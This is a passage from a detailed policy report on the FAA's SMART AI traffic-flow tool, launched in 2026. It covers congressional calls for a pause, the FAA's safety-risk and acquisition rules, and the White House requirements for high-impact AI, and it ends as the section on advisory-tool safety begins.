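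It is easy to believe that controllers got short notice of the date, since the FAA did not announce the Washington launch until the day it happened. The claim that controllers had no part in the design is harder to assess. It rests on what at least one unnamed source told Beyer, and a few controllers could have advised the developer without their colleagues in Washington knowing. If Beyer's information is correct, Alaska Airlines, which helped build Flyways, had more influence on the technology than the FAA's controllers did.

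### The choice of Washington and the airport authorities

Belmore and Ryan both covered the FAA's launch announcement, and neither reported a reason for starting in Washington. The lawmakers complained in October that local officials had received no explanation. They asked the FAA which factors it had considered and who had made the decision.

There are sensible reasons to choose the region, though they are inferred rather than stated by the FAA. Planning further ahead could help in such crowded airspace, and the nearby command center makes it easier for the people running the trial to work together. A tool that works in Washington is also more likely to work in other busy areas than one tested somewhere quiet.

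Some of these features are also arguments for starting elsewhere, because a wrong forecast causes more trouble in a region with little slack. The region was also coping with the March equipment failures at Potomac TRACON and a shortage of controllers in the Reagan National tower. At an easier site, staff could have learned how the tool behaved where mistakes would have done less harm.

SMART's effect on delays is also hard to measure in Washington, because the lower arrival rate at Reagan National and the introduction of metering affect delays too. If flights run more smoothly in autumn 2026 than a year earlier, the FAA will have trouble working out how much of the improvement is due to SMART. A comparison with similar airports that did not yet have the tool would help, but only as long as the FAA did not extend it to them.

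Beyer said residents were still uncertain about air safety after the collision, and the October letter described the region as "still reeling". This unease was a good reason to explain SMART to the public before switching it on, though it is not evidence that the tool was dangerous.

The Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority runs Reagan National and Dulles, and the Maryland Aviation Administration, a state agency, runs Baltimore/Washington. The lawmakers asked the FAA what consultations it had held with each of them. Neither appears to have commented publicly on the launch, so it is unclear whether the FAA briefed them privately.

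The FAA's flight planning affects airport operators, even though they do not control the airspace. A departing airplane that waits at its gate to avoid congestion occupies a gate that the next arrival may need. If SMART shifts delay from the air to the ground, as its supporters hope, airports will have to find space for the waiting airplanes.

### Beyer's call for suspension

Beyer co-chairs the bipartisan Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, and about 24 million people a year travel through the airport in his district. On launch day he issued a statement, *Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA* (2026), calling on the FAA to suspend SMART immediately. He said the FAA should not use his constituents as "guinea pigs" for an unproven system. He objected that the administration had done very little to inform travelers before introducing the tool in one of the world's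 most complex airspaces. He cited the claims about controllers, as well as Politico's report that the airlines were privately panicking over the hasty rollout.

Beyer also said it was unacceptable to use AI as a substitute for rebuilding the controller workforce. The FAA is hiring, and says it brought a record 4,000 people into its hiring pipeline in the first 18 months of the Trump administration. It also says it has about 11,000 controllers in its towers, the most in a decade. The GAO found that controller numbers fell over roughly the same decade, so the two agencies are probably counting different groups. Beyer's charge still has some basis, because the FAA expects in its May workforce plan that technology will let it manage with fewer controllers than it once planned.

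His statement overreached in places. He said SMART "holds Americans' lives in its hands", which is true of air traffic control but exaggerates the role of a tool that plans schedules and routes. He wanted the suspension to last at least until controller feedback and independently verified stress testing had established "beyond doubt" that the technology was safe, but no test of a forecasting tool can remove all doubt. Independent stress testing is a more reasonable demand. It could show how SMART behaves in severe storms, or when some of its 200 data streams fail, without relying only on assurances from the FAA or the developer.

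Beyer later spoke with Bedford and called it "a good conversation" that had helped ease some of his worries, according to *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026), published on 2 October. A week later, Beyer co-led the October letter, which Wilkinson took as a sign that at least some of his concerns remained. In an accompanying statement, Beyer no longer used the words "beyond doubt". He still wanted controller feedback and independently verified testing, and now also wanted the FAA to explain the findings clearly to the public.

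## What did the October letter say and ask for?

In the October letter, a group of Democratic lawmakers asked Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy and FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford to temporarily stop using SMART and to answer a long list of questions about it.

### Who signed it, and when

Six House members led the letter, according to *Ocasio-Cortez, McClain Delaney, Beyer, Mfume, Subramanyam, and Elfreth Lead Calls to Pause* (2026), a press release from Rep. Ocasio-Cortez's office. April McClain Delaney, Kweisi Mfume and Sarah Elfreth represent districts in Maryland, Don Beyer and Suhas Subramanyam represent districts in Virginia, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez represents part of New York City. Accounts differ on who led the group, partly because Ocasio-Cortez and McClain Delaney each issued a press release with her own name first. Ryan (2026), in *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool*,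 wrote that McClain Delaney led it.

The letter had 25 signatories, according to Airways Magazine's *Lawmakers Urge FAA to Pause AI Air Traffic Management System*. Shepardson reported that they included Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and Representatives Jamie Raskin of Maryland and Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, though press coverage often called the group House Democrats.

The letter is dated Friday 9 October, the start of a holiday weekend, and Targeted News Service carried McClain Delaney's announcement that day. Most of the coverage came on Tuesday 13 October, when Ocasio-Cortez's office issued its own release. One version of Shepardson's Reuters report gave Tuesday as the day of the request. The letter is easy to confuse with the audit request, a separate letter that Democrats on the House Transportation Committee sent to the GAO that Tuesday.

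The lawmakers wanted answers by Monday 19 October, which left the FAA four full working days after the holiday. That is little time to write careful answers to so many questions, but enough to hand over any approvals and safety documents it had completed before the launch.

### The argument for a pause

The lawmakers' main complaint, in the text published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, was that they had not seen any safety evaluation or test report. They would know what they had seen, but their description of SMART as adding "new, untested layers" to air traffic control is an inference, since the FAA could have tested the tool without showing them the results. Airways Magazine reported that the FAA told The Washington Sun on 13 October that it was continuing to test SMART, train employees and assess the program. If so, SMART was not wholly untested, but FAA staff were already using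 it while testing continued.

On training, the lawmakers again reported only what they knew, and cited unnamed sources for the claim that front-line workers had little or no notice. The FAA's reply about continuing training does not show what those workers knew on 21 September. Airways Magazine found no details of what SMART training local decision-makers had completed or how the FAA had checked their competence.

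They also objected to holding the trial in a busy region where a collision had recently killed 67 people. The deaths and heavy traffic are documented, but the conclusion that Washington was a poor place for a trial is a judgment. The lawmakers could have supported it better by citing the NTSB's final report instead of a news story from the day after the collision. The report contains 74 findings and 50 safety recommendations, according to the NTSB's *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026). It lists traffic flow management among the contributing factors, which would have connected the collision directly to the kind of work SMART does.

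The lawmakers also left out the March equipment failures at Potomac TRACON, although Beyer, Subramanyam, Elfreth and Van Hollen had all signed the April letter about them (Rep. McClellan's office, 2026). Recent breakdowns at the facility that handles all three airports are a more practical reason for caution than the region's grief. The lawmakers instead mentioned the March 2026 runway crash at LaGuardia Airport in New York, which killed two people and hurt dozens. Planning flights hours ahead does little to prevent runway crashes.

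The shortage of controllers is well documented. Their numbers fell while flights rose 10% in a decade, according to Rep. Garamendi's office. The lawmakers inferred that giving tired staff new technology could do harm, and they cited research on automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice too readily. Bedford drew the opposite conclusion. He told senators that the FAA was still struggling to reach the staffing it needed and that technology should reduce the strain, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Administrator Bedford Updates Senate Commerce on Post DCA-Crash Safety Improvements*. Both could be right at different times, because learning a new program takes up staff time at first, while accurate forecasts may save time later by preventing overloads.

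The lawmakers argued by analogy from other AI systems. They cited news reports of cybersecurity incidents and "unpredictable behavior", then wrote that they were deeply concerned about putting "any AI-enabled system" into air traffic control. Taken literally, that is an objection to every use of AI in the field, however simple the software. Their request was narrower, since they asked only for a pause and also called modernization urgent.

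Finally, the lawmakers appealed to public concern about AI in critical systems. They cited no source, though Wilkinson reported that public concern about AI was rising. Such concern is a good reason for the FAA to publish its test results, but it doesn't show how well SMART works.

The lawmakers also cited the full $875 million contract as if it paid for SMART alone.

The lawmakers argue that nobody outside the FAA could tell whether SMART was safe, and that the agency should have explained itself before the launch. Their letter does not show that SMART is dangerous.

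### The questions about testing

The lawmakers grouped their questions under three headings. The first six, under "Pre-Deployment Testing & Evaluations", are the most technical.

The House Democrats first asked whether the FAA had made an In-Service Decision, its formal approval for a new system to enter operational use. If so, they wanted to know which official made it, when, and on what basis. They also asked whether the Air Traffic Organization, the FAA branch that runs air traffic services, had decided on its own, or whether the Transportation Department's leaders had directed or approved the launch date.

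A full answer would name the official, give a date before 21 September, include the signed approval and list any problems still unresolved at signing. It would also show who chose the launch date and whether the safety staff had agreed to it. If political appointees set a date first, engineers may have to fit their testing into the time left. Nothing public shows that this happened with SMART, but it is reasonable to ask because managers had already dismissed one request to reduce traffic at Reagan National as "too political".

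The lawmakers then asked for the signed document from Safety Risk Management, the FAA's process for identifying and controlling the hazards of a change. They also asked whether the agency had waived or shortened any step to meet the launch date. The FAA could answer these questions easily. If the document exists, its date and signatures would show whether the agency finished it in time.

Question 4 is the most demanding. It covers which AI models SMART uses, how the FAA checked their accuracy, and how the tool performs in severe weather, with degraded data or during a system outage. An average accuracy figure would not be enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool forecasts congestion correctly 98% of the time on 90 calm days and 60% of the time on 10 stormy days. Its overall accuracy is

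0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 60% = 94.2%

which sounds excellent, although the tool is wrong 40% of the time on the days when planners most need it.

A useful answer would therefore report calm and stormy days separately, and show how accuracy falls as forecasts extend further ahead. It should cover only days that the developer did not use to build the models. It should also compare SMART's forecasts with those from the FAA's existing software for the same days, because even a poor forecast can be better than the one planners already have.

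Engineers can test how SMART handles degraded data by cutting off or corrupting its data streams one at a time and measuring how much worse its recommendations become. Out-of-date data may be more dangerous than missing data, because a weather map that stopped updating an hour ago can look normal, while a blank one is obvious. The FAA would need to show that the software warns its users in both cases. The FAA should also explain which system planners fall back on during an outage, how quickly they can switch, and what happens to flights that have already received a changed departure time.

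The lawmakers also asked about the choice of Washington. They asked whether the department had classified SMART as high-impact AI, a category in the White House budget office's rules for government AI that requires extra safeguards, and requested the paperwork whether the answer was yes or no.

### The questions about consultation and training

Under "Stakeholder Consultation & Training", the lawmakers asked what advice the FAA had sought before the launch and what feedback it had received. They named the Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority, the Maryland Aviation Administration, the controllers' union NATCA, and the airlines. A full answer would have to include what people objected to and what the FAA changed as a result, as well as a list of meetings.

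The House Democrats asked what training staff had received and how SMART would fit into existing systems. They also asked whether the FAA had met any duty to consult its unions, and what notice it had given them and when. The answer about notice could help settle the dispute over how much warning workers had before the launch. If the FAA sent NATCA a detailed notice in July, that would weaken the claim that workers had only a few days' warning, although a union's leaders can know about a change long before the staff on shift do. If the first notice went out in mid-September, the unnamed sources were probably right.

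In Question 10, the lawmakers asked what happens after a local facility's leader accepts a recommendation, and whether controllers and traffic management specialists can still override it. The FAA had said publicly that these leaders could accept or decline recommendations, but that assurance didn't cover what happens afterward. For example, a manager might accept a plan in the morning that brings extra arrivals to Reagan National at 6 p.m., and by 5 p.m. the coordinator on duty might see fog forming over the river. If the coordinator can cancel the plan at once, human oversight still works. If canceling takes a manager's permission and a call to the command center, the plan may go ahead because nobody could stop it in time. Airways Magazine also singled out this question as more specific than the FAA's assurance.

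The lawmakers asked how much weight staff should give SMART's recommendations compared with other factors. The question is important for planners but makes less sense for controllers, who do not use SMART to separate aircraft. A good answer for planners would include written guidance and examples of when to reject a recommendation.

They also asked how the FAA records and evaluates accepted and overridden recommendations, and whether it enters them in the National Traffic Management Log, the agency's record of traffic restrictions. A complete record would include the forecast behind each recommendation, who accepted or overrode it, when and why they did so, and how the traffic and weather then developed. It would have to include overridden recommendations because, without them, the FAA could not learn whether its staff were catching the software's mistakes or rejecting good advice.

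The FAA can't tell from the acceptance rate alone whether the software's recommendations are good. If staff accept 970 of 1,000, the software may be very good, or busy people may be approving whatever appears on the screen. To find out which, the FAA would have to look at the recommendations that turned out badly and check whether planners had information at the time that should have led them to refuse.

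### The 90-day evaluation and oversight

The last section, "Assessments & Oversight", concerns the 90-day evaluation that the lawmakers understood SMART would undergo in Washington before the FAA used it nationwide. They asked what data the agency would track, which measures would determine whether the evaluation had succeeded, who would conduct it, and what benchmarks the tool had to meet before the rollout continued. Answers were due on day 28, so an on-time reply would have let Congress see the criteria with most of the evaluation still ahead.

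A press release from Ocasio-Cortez's office gave a different schedule from the letter she co-led. In the release, she said the FAA planned to expand SMART nationwide "in the following 90 days", which suggests the expansion would happen during those 90 days. In the letter, the expansion comes after the evaluation. This matters because if the FAA expanded SMART before the trial ended, it could not use the full results to decide whether to expand it.

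To define success properly, the FAA would have to choose its measures and pass marks before seeing the results. Otherwise it could pick whichever figures looked best in December. Average delay would be a poor measure on its own, because cancelled flights usually drop out of the average. Delays can also fall because planners send more airplanes through a busy area, which leaves controllers with less room for error. The FAA would therefore need to count cancellations and track controllers' workload, including how often traffic exceeded the level a facility had agreed to handle.

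It would also need a fair comparison, ideally between days with similar weather and schedules, because SMART was not the only recent change at Reagan National. It matters who does this work, since the FAA and the developer both have an interest in a favorable result.

The lawmakers did not mention a weakness in the trial's timing. A trial from late September to late December includes the Thanksgiving rush and perhaps some snow, but misses the summer thunderstorms that cause many of the worst delays in the eastern United States. Even good results would therefore show only part of how well SMART handles severe weather. The FAA could partly make up for this by running the software on recorded data from past summers.

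The lawmakers also asked for a plan to earn the public's trust, the name of whoever would oversee SMART, and the arrangements for independent oversight, including NTSB review after an incident. Ryan reported that they also wanted to know who would be responsible if a recommendation contributed to a safety incident. The FAA's assurance that a human always decides does not fully answer this. The manager who accepted a bad recommendation might be responsible, but may have had no way of knowing that the forecast was wrong. A full answer would set out the duties of the local manager, the specialists who forwarded the recommendation, the FAA officials who approved the software, and Air Space Intelligence, which built it.

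### A pause, not a ban

The lawmakers asked the FAA to "pause any use of the SMART tool" until they could better understand its decision-making, the rollout and the evaluation plan. They did not ask the FAA to cancel the contract, stop developing the software or give up AI in flow planning.

The lawmakers set a loose condition for ending the pause. They did not specify which answers would satisfy them or who among the 25 would decide, and they set no safety standard. The FAA could technically have met the condition by explaining that it had done hardly any testing, because the lawmakers would then have understood its decision-making. In practice, that answer would have led to stronger demands.

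A more serious problem is that "any use" would seem to include the 90-day evaluation, which was meant to produce some of the evidence the lawmakers wanted. The FAA could have avoided this by running SMART in the background, with specialists comparing its forecasts with what happened but changing no flights because of it. That would have measured accuracy without the risk from bad recommendations, but it could not have shown how staff behave when they rely on the tool or whether its recommendations reduce delays. The lawmakers did not propose this compromise, and their wording leaves it unclear whether they would have accepted it.

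A short pause in October would also have been fairly easy to carry out, because the FAA was still using SMART in a limited mode at three airports and the older planning software was still running. A pause would have allowed whatever delays SMART was preventing, which nobody outside the agency could estimate.

### Where the sponsors went further

The lawmakers accurately wrote in the letter that SMART helps "manage" air traffic. In her press release, Ocasio-Cortez called it a tool "to help control air traffic", which suggests that it helps keep aircraft apart. Wilkinson also quotes Beyer calling it an "air traffic control tool". There is some of this confusion in the letter too, where the lawmakers repeatedly refer to AI in "air traffic control systems" and to life-or-death decisions.

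Ocasio-Cortez also said that the FAA had launched SMART without "sufficiently consulting air traffic controllers and safety experts." She stated this as fact, but in the letter she and her colleagues only reported what unnamed sources had told them about short notice and asked the FAA whom it had consulted. Wilkinson reported that the group had called the launch rushed and reckless, which is harsher than the letter's main charge of an "egregious lack of transparency."

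In his statement, Beyer said the FAA must demonstrate that SMART is safe and reliable before deploying it. The letter asked for less, since an explanation could be enough to end the pause it requested. McClain Delaney's statement was closest to the letter. She said she supported modernization and asked the FAA to pause the rollout, show the safety testing and "explain who is accountable when something goes wrong."

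The looser claim that SMART helps control traffic made the request easier to dismiss. Duffy answered that claim well on television on 13 October, when he said that controllers would always control the airspace. But he did not address who had approved the launch, how the tool handles bad data or how the FAA would judge the trial.

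## What testing and approval did federal rules require?

Before using SMART, the FAA had to assess how the tool could affect safety and have senior managers sign the assessment. Under White House rules, it probably also had to apply extra safeguards for high-impact AI, certify SMART as a pilot project, or explain in writing why the safeguards did not apply. The agency's purchasing rules are looser and seem to allow a trial at a few sites before formal approval. By mid-October 2026, the lawmakers asking about SMART had seen no document showing that the FAA had taken any of these steps, though it may have taken them.

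### When a change needs a safety assessment

The FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (2026) contains the rules for Safety Risk Management, the process for controlling the hazards of a change. The agency reissued the manual in July, two months before SMART's launch. The rules apply to any change that could affect the safety of air traffic management. Flow planning is part of air traffic management, so SMART needs an assessment even though it controls no aircraft.

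If a change is routine and can't add a hazard, the person proposing it describes it, explains why it is harmless and files a short form called an SRM Safety Decision. For riskier changes, the FAA convenes a panel of experts and affected staff, who assess the hazards and write a full safety document. Staff can use a lighter process, run by email, for local changes, but the FAA does not allow it for changes that involve new systems.

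The FAA's examples of changes that commonly need a panel include live tests, demonstrations, prototypes, new systems used in air traffic control, and new functions for decision support tools. SMART fits at least part of this list. The FAA could still argue for the short form, because planners already delay and reroute flights under established procedures, and SMART only suggests when to do so. But the agency warns in the manual that unexpected safety events often happen while staff get used to a new way of working, which is a good reason to convene a panel for SMART.

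If the FAA completed only a Safety Decision, it could truthfully tell the lawmakers that it had followed the process, but the form would contain no hazard ratings.

In an emergency, the FAA can change equipment first and assess the risk within 30 days. This exception is for unforeseen problems, such as a lack of replacement parts, so it would not cover a launch the agency had been planning since at least June.

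### Rating a wrong forecast

Suppose SMART forecasts that an airport can land 30 flights an hour, but fog cuts the number to 24. Planners let 30 flights an hour depart for the airport, and too many airplanes reach the approach facility at once. A panel would start by describing the people, equipment, procedures and conditions involved. It would then name the hazard, an overloaded arrival stream, and list the harm it could credibly cause.

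The panel rates the severity of each effect on a five-level scale:

- **Minimal:** there is no immediate safety consequence. For example, an airplane breaks off its landing and goes around without trouble.
- **Minor:** two airplanes come closer than normal but stay more than 500 feet apart, with ample time to react.
- **Major:** they come within 100 to 500 feet of each other, and controllers notice late or not at all.
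- **Hazardous:** they miss each other by chance, typically by less than 100 feet.
- **Catastrophic:** at least one person dies.

Next comes likelihood, which the panel estimates with a simple division:

likelihood = expected number of occurrences ÷ number of operations exposed to the hazard

An effect is "frequent" if it happens at least once in 1,000 operations. Below that, it is "probable" down to once in 100,000, "remote" down to once in 10 million, and "extremely remote" down to once in a billion. Anything rarer is "extremely improbable". These thresholds count flights, which are easier to follow and which the FAA often uses for approach facilities. For new systems, the agency counts hours of operation instead.

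The numbers in this table are invented and assume 500,000 operations a year.

| Effect of the overload | Severity | Expected per year | Rate per operation | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go-around with no conflict | Minimal | 600 | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | Frequent |
| Airplanes closer than normal, over 500 feet apart | Minor | 40 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | Probable |
| Airplanes 100 to 500 feet apart, noticed late | Major | 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Remote |
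| Fatal collision | Catastrophic | 0.0001 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Extremely improbable |

The panel plots each effect on a risk matrix, a grid of severity against likelihood. A red square means high risk, and the FAA can't make the change until it has reduced that risk. Yellow means medium risk, which the agency can accept if it monitors the results. Green means low risk, but the panel still has to write a monitoring plan with at least one measurable target.

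The fatal collision falls in a square split between two colors, because an extremely improbable catastrophe is a medium risk unless a single failure could cause it, which makes the risk high. A wrong forecast can't cause a collision by itself, because controllers still keep the airplanes apart, so this effect is a medium risk. The hazard as a whole is at least medium, because the panel looks for the highest risk among its effects.

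The result is sensitive to guesses about very rare events. If the panel expected a collision once in 1,000 years instead of once in 10,000, the rate would be 2 × 10⁻⁹, which is classed as "extremely remote" rather than "extremely improbable." The allowance for a medium rating would then no longer apply.

A 90-day trial can't measure rates this low. At 500,000 operations a year, the trial would cover about 123,000, far too few to detect an event that happens once in 10 million. Panels instead rely on computer models, data from similar changes and, if nothing better exists, expert judgment. The FAA tells them to monitor milder problems that happen more often, which for SMART could mean overloaded facilities.

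A panel might also leave out the collision. The FAA counts only effects that are reasonable to expect within 30 years, the lifetime of a typical air traffic control system, so a collision expected once in 10,000 years would probably not count. But the NTSB listed traffic flow management among the contributing factors in the 2025 collision, so a panel that ignored the possibility would need a good explanation.

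The FAA's main public assurance is that a person reviews every recommendation, but that review gets limited credit in this process. A panel can count a safeguard as an existing control only if it is already part of the air traffic system and has proved effective. Controllers' work in separating aircraft qualifies. In September, planners had no record of catching SMART's mistakes, so their review would count only as a planned safeguard, which the FAA would have to put in place by the launch and then check.

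### Who has to sign

The required signatures depend on whether a change is local or national. The FAA treats a change as national if it has high visibility, if it results from decisions by FAA executives or Cabinet officials, or if many facilities will use it. SMART was clearly national, even when it covered only three airports, because the Transportation Secretary unveiled it and the FAA already planned to extend it across the country.

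For a national change with no hazards, the headquarters directors of the affected branches and a director from the safety office sign the document. If there are hazards, a manager from the affected organization must also accept the remaining risk in writing before the change takes effect. The developer can't accept that risk for the FAA. If any hazard starts out as high risk, the Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service, which independently oversees the Air Traffic Organization, must approve the plan to reduce it. When several FAA branches share an assessment, they normally use an agency-wide risk matrix under a separate FAA order.

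A facility must carry out its own assessment before adopting the change if it has hazards that the national assessment missed or can't meet one of the safety requirements. Potomac TRACON is an obvious candidate for a local assessment because it has so little room to hold arrivals. The en route centers should have checked for local hazards before they began using SMART in November.

### Testing and the In-Service Decision

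The FAA's acquisition rules cover how it buys, tests and introduces new systems. The FAA's *Acquisition Management Policy* (2016) required developmental, operational and site testing. Developmental testing checks that a system meets its requirements and works with other systems. Operational testing checks whether it is suitable and effective in real work, and site testing covers the places where staff will use it. The tests are mainly meant to help officials decide whether a system is ready for use, according to the FAA's *Test and Evaluation Process Guidelines* (2020).

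Before making an In-Service Decision, officials needed the following, according to a page archived in 2016, the FAA's *In-Service Decision*:

- a successful demonstration at a key test site
- satisfactory reports from operational testing
- an approved safety risk management document
- a security authorization
- agreement from stakeholders that the system is ready
- a completed checklist, a briefing and plans for any remaining work

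Some programs also needed an independent assessment of whether they were ready for operational use. The FAA chose these programs based on factors such as complexity, cost and safety risk. SMART looks like a reasonable candidate because it has a 12-year contract and a planned nationwide role, but it would have needed the assessment only if the FAA had designated it.

The list suggests that a limited trial can begin without an In-Service Decision, because officials need a demonstration at a key site before they decide. If Washington was SMART's key site, the FAA could answer "no" to the lawmakers' first question without admitting it had broken its rules. The agency would still have needed a safety assessment, because the safety manual covers live trials.

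The FAA's *Acquisition Management Policy* (2018) also allows the agency to demonstrate immature technology in a "controlled operational environment" before it decides to invest. SMART does not fit this description well, since the FAA had already signed the contract and let its planners act on the tool's recommendations from the first day.

SMART became much harder to call a trial on 10 November, when the FAA extended it nationwide, which is deployment by any ordinary meaning of the word. Under the policies described here, the agency should by then have made an In-Service Decision or obtained a waiver. According to the FAA's *AMS Policy vs Guidance*, staff need a waiver in advance from the agency's Acquisition Executive to depart from mandatory acquisition policy. The FAA revises its acquisition policies regularly, so the details may have changed by 2026.

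The FAA describes SMART as part of FMDS, its new flow management system, so it may plan a single In-Service Decision for both. That is a possible defense, but facilities across the country could then be using SMART long before anyone formally approved it.

These rules also apply when the FAA buys finished software. Under the 2018 policy, FAA staff should prefer low-risk commercial products, but still choose them through the ordinary process and assess their safety. The safety manual covers new air traffic systems whether or not the acquisition rules apply, and it requires the FAA to assess even a system it does not buy as if it were acquiring it. Air Space Intelligence's record with airlines could therefore support a safety assessment but not replace one.

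### The White House rules on high-impact AI

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It encourages federal agencies to use AI and reserves its strictest safeguards for "high-impact" uses. AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on interests such as civil rights, access to government services, human health and safety, and critical infrastructure.

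OMB also lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact. One entry covers "safety-critical functions" of several kinds of system, including "traffic control systems and other systems controlling physical transit". The lawmakers quoted the second phrase in the October letter, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, and wrote that OMB categorizes such AI as high-impact. That overstates the rule, because an agency can rebut the presumption and because the lawmakers left out the words "safety-critical functions", which appear to apply to the whole entry.

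SMART almost certainly counts as AI under the memorandum. The FAA calls it AI, and Transportation Secretary Duffy called it "dumb AI". OMB makes no exception for simple systems, but it does exclude software that only follows rules written by people. SMART's recommendations might be exempt on their own if they come from ordinary optimization, but the whole tool would still count if its forecasts use machine learning.

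#### Is a planning tool high-impact?

The argument against classifying SMART as high-impact is that it has no safety-critical function. Controllers keep aircraft apart whatever the tool recommends, and a bad recommendation normally causes a delay. Planners also have other sources, including weather reports, the older flow management software and their own experience. OMB accepts that AI can be part of a process in a high-impact category without being a principal basis for the decision. The argument also fits Duffy's statement at the launch, reported by Wilkinson, that the tool "won't manage airspace" but would provide better information for managing it.

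However, SMART does more than display information. The FAA's launch announcement, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Delivers State-of-the Art Air Traffic Control*, describes a platform that combines 200 data streams "to produce recommendations". No planner can check 200 streams by hand. If planners usually accept the tool's recommendations, its output is a principal basis for their decisions. OMB also specifies that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so the fact that a human always decides doesn't settle whether SMART is high-impact.

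The type of effect is also in dispute. Airlines must obey a ground delay program, so a recommendation that leads to one has a binding effect on flights. OMB's definition lists critical infrastructure separately from human safety, and the air traffic system plausibly qualifies. On that reading, a large effect on the flow of flights could meet the definition even if nobody is in danger. But elsewhere in the memorandum, OMB summarizes the test as an effect on "rights or safety", which favors the FAA.

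The case for including SMART is somewhat stronger, because flow planning can affect safety and the tool is meant to guide it. How planners use SMART would decide the question. The FAA has a good case that SMART is only one input among several if planners reject many of its recommendations and can explain why, but not if they accept nearly all of them within seconds.

The FAA probably had to record its decision even if its reading of the rules is correct. When an agency decides that AI in one of the listed categories is not high-impact, an official must document that decision and notify the agency's chief AI officer. The FAA could avoid this only by arguing that SMART falls outside the traffic control category, which would be hard to defend because the Transportation Department promoted the tool as "air traffic control" technology in the headline of its announcement.

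#### What the safeguards involve

If SMART is high-impact, the FAA must test it before deployment under conditions that reflect its expected use. Even if the agency lacks access to the developer's code or models, it must still test the tool, for example by feeding it data and examining the output.

The agency must also complete an AI impact assessment before deployment. It covers the tool's purpose, its expected benefits compared with the existing process, the quality of its data, its possible harms and its costs. Someone who did not work on the tool must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. The reviewer can work for the same agency, so this review falls short of the independent verification Representative Beyer wanted.

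The other safeguards continue after launch. Staff need training specific to the tool and periodic assessments of how well they interpret its output. The agency must monitor the tool's performance, provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, build in a fail-safe. Where appropriate, it must let people affected by decisions appeal them and let users and the public give feedback. For SMART, an appeal might mean an airline asking a person to review a proposed delay while there is still time to change it.

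OMB gave agencies 365 days to put these safeguards in place, so the deadline passed in April 2026, five months before SMART's launch. If an agency's high-impact AI does not comply, the agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". So if SMART was high-impact and had no exemption or waiver, White House rules required the pause the lawmakers requested, at least until the FAA completed the safeguards.

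#### Waivers and pilot projects

The chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system only if the safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must explain the decision in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year. Meeting the September launch date would be a weak reason for a waiver, since the FAA's older planning software was still running.

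The exemption for pilot projects fits the Washington launch better. A pilot project can go ahead without the full safeguards if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it. The agency must still apply the safeguards where practicable. When possible, it must also let people who may interact with the AI choose whether to take part, with enough notice to make an informed decision.

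A 90-day evaluation at three airports could meet the limits on scale and duration. It is less clear that it met the condition on choice, because airlines didn't know three days before the launch whether they could opt out. The FAA could reply that it couldn't let airlines opt out, since a delay program works only if every airline follows it. That may be true for airlines, but it doesn't excuse giving them or FAA staff too little notice.

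The exemption could hardly cover nationwide use, even if the FAA called the expansion a second pilot, because the tool's scale was no longer limited after 10 November. From that date, the FAA needed to have completed the safeguards, obtained waivers, or documented that SMART was not high-impact.

### What is public about SMART's compliance

In an audit request dated 13 October, Democrats on the House Transportation Committee, which oversees the FAA, asked the GAO to examine the agency's safety risk management for SMART, Wilkinson reported. The request suggests that they, like the lawmakers behind the October letter, did not have the safety documents, though it does not show whether the documents existed.

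How much to read into the lack of a public document depends on whether the rules require the FAA to publish it.

| Record | Where it should be | Must the public see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Decision or full safety document | The FAA's internal safety tracking system | The FAA files it internally |
| AI impact assessment | Agency files, ready for OMB | OMB does not require publication |
| Certification as a pilot | The department's central records | OMB does not require publication |
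| Decision that SMART is not high-impact | The chief AI officer's records | Yes, in summary |
| Waiver of a safeguard | The chief AI officer's records, with a report to OMB | Yes, in summary |
| Entry in the AI inventory | The department's annual list | Yes |

The lack of a public safety document is therefore weak evidence that the FAA skipped the assessment. The agency could have a complete, signed file in its tracking system.

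A missing summary under the White House rules would be more informative, because OMB requires agencies to publish a summary of each waiver and each decision that a listed use is not high-impact, to the extent the law allows, or to state publicly that they have none. If the Transportation Department has published no summary for SMART, it may have treated the tool as high-impact and completed the safeguards, certified it as a pilot, decided that the listed categories don't cover it, or failed to follow the rules. The lawmakers asked for records that would distinguish between most of these possibilities.

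The FAA said on 13 October that it was still testing SMART. That does not show whether it had met the federal requirements, because testing should continue after a launch under both the safety manual and the White House rules. The high-impact safeguards also require testing before deployment, and the statement does not show what the FAA had finished by 21 September.

The department's AI inventory lists the ways it uses AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to include pilots and projects in development as well as systems in full use, so a pilot exemption would not keep SMART off the list. However, the 2025 inventory was due on 22 December 2025, six months before the FAA announced the contract. If SMART is missing from that edition, the project may have started too late to be included. The next edition will be a better test of whether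 the department reports SMART, because the tool was in use by September 2026. OMB also encourages agencies to update their public lists during the year, but does not require it.

The FAA also published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It sets out principles and priorities for the safe use of AI in aviation, but it does not create an approval process or set a test that a traffic planning tool must pass before use. Its most relevant idea for SMART is the distinction between AI that stops learning before it enters service and AI that keeps learning from new data. If SMART's models are fixed, a safety assessment stays valid until the developer changes the software or the FAA uses it differently. If they keep learning, the tool that staff use in December may behave differently from the one the FAA assessed in September, so the agency would need to keep testing it.

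## Can a tool that only advises make flying less safe?

An advisory tool can make flying less safe if people act on its bad advice and leave a controller with more aircraft than one person can comfortably handle. Several people and safeguards can still prevent a collision after a bad SMART recommendation, so most mistakes should only cause delays. How often a mistake makes flying less safe depends largely on how well FAA staff check the tool's output, and research on automation gives some reason to doubt that they will always do so well.

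### The government's case

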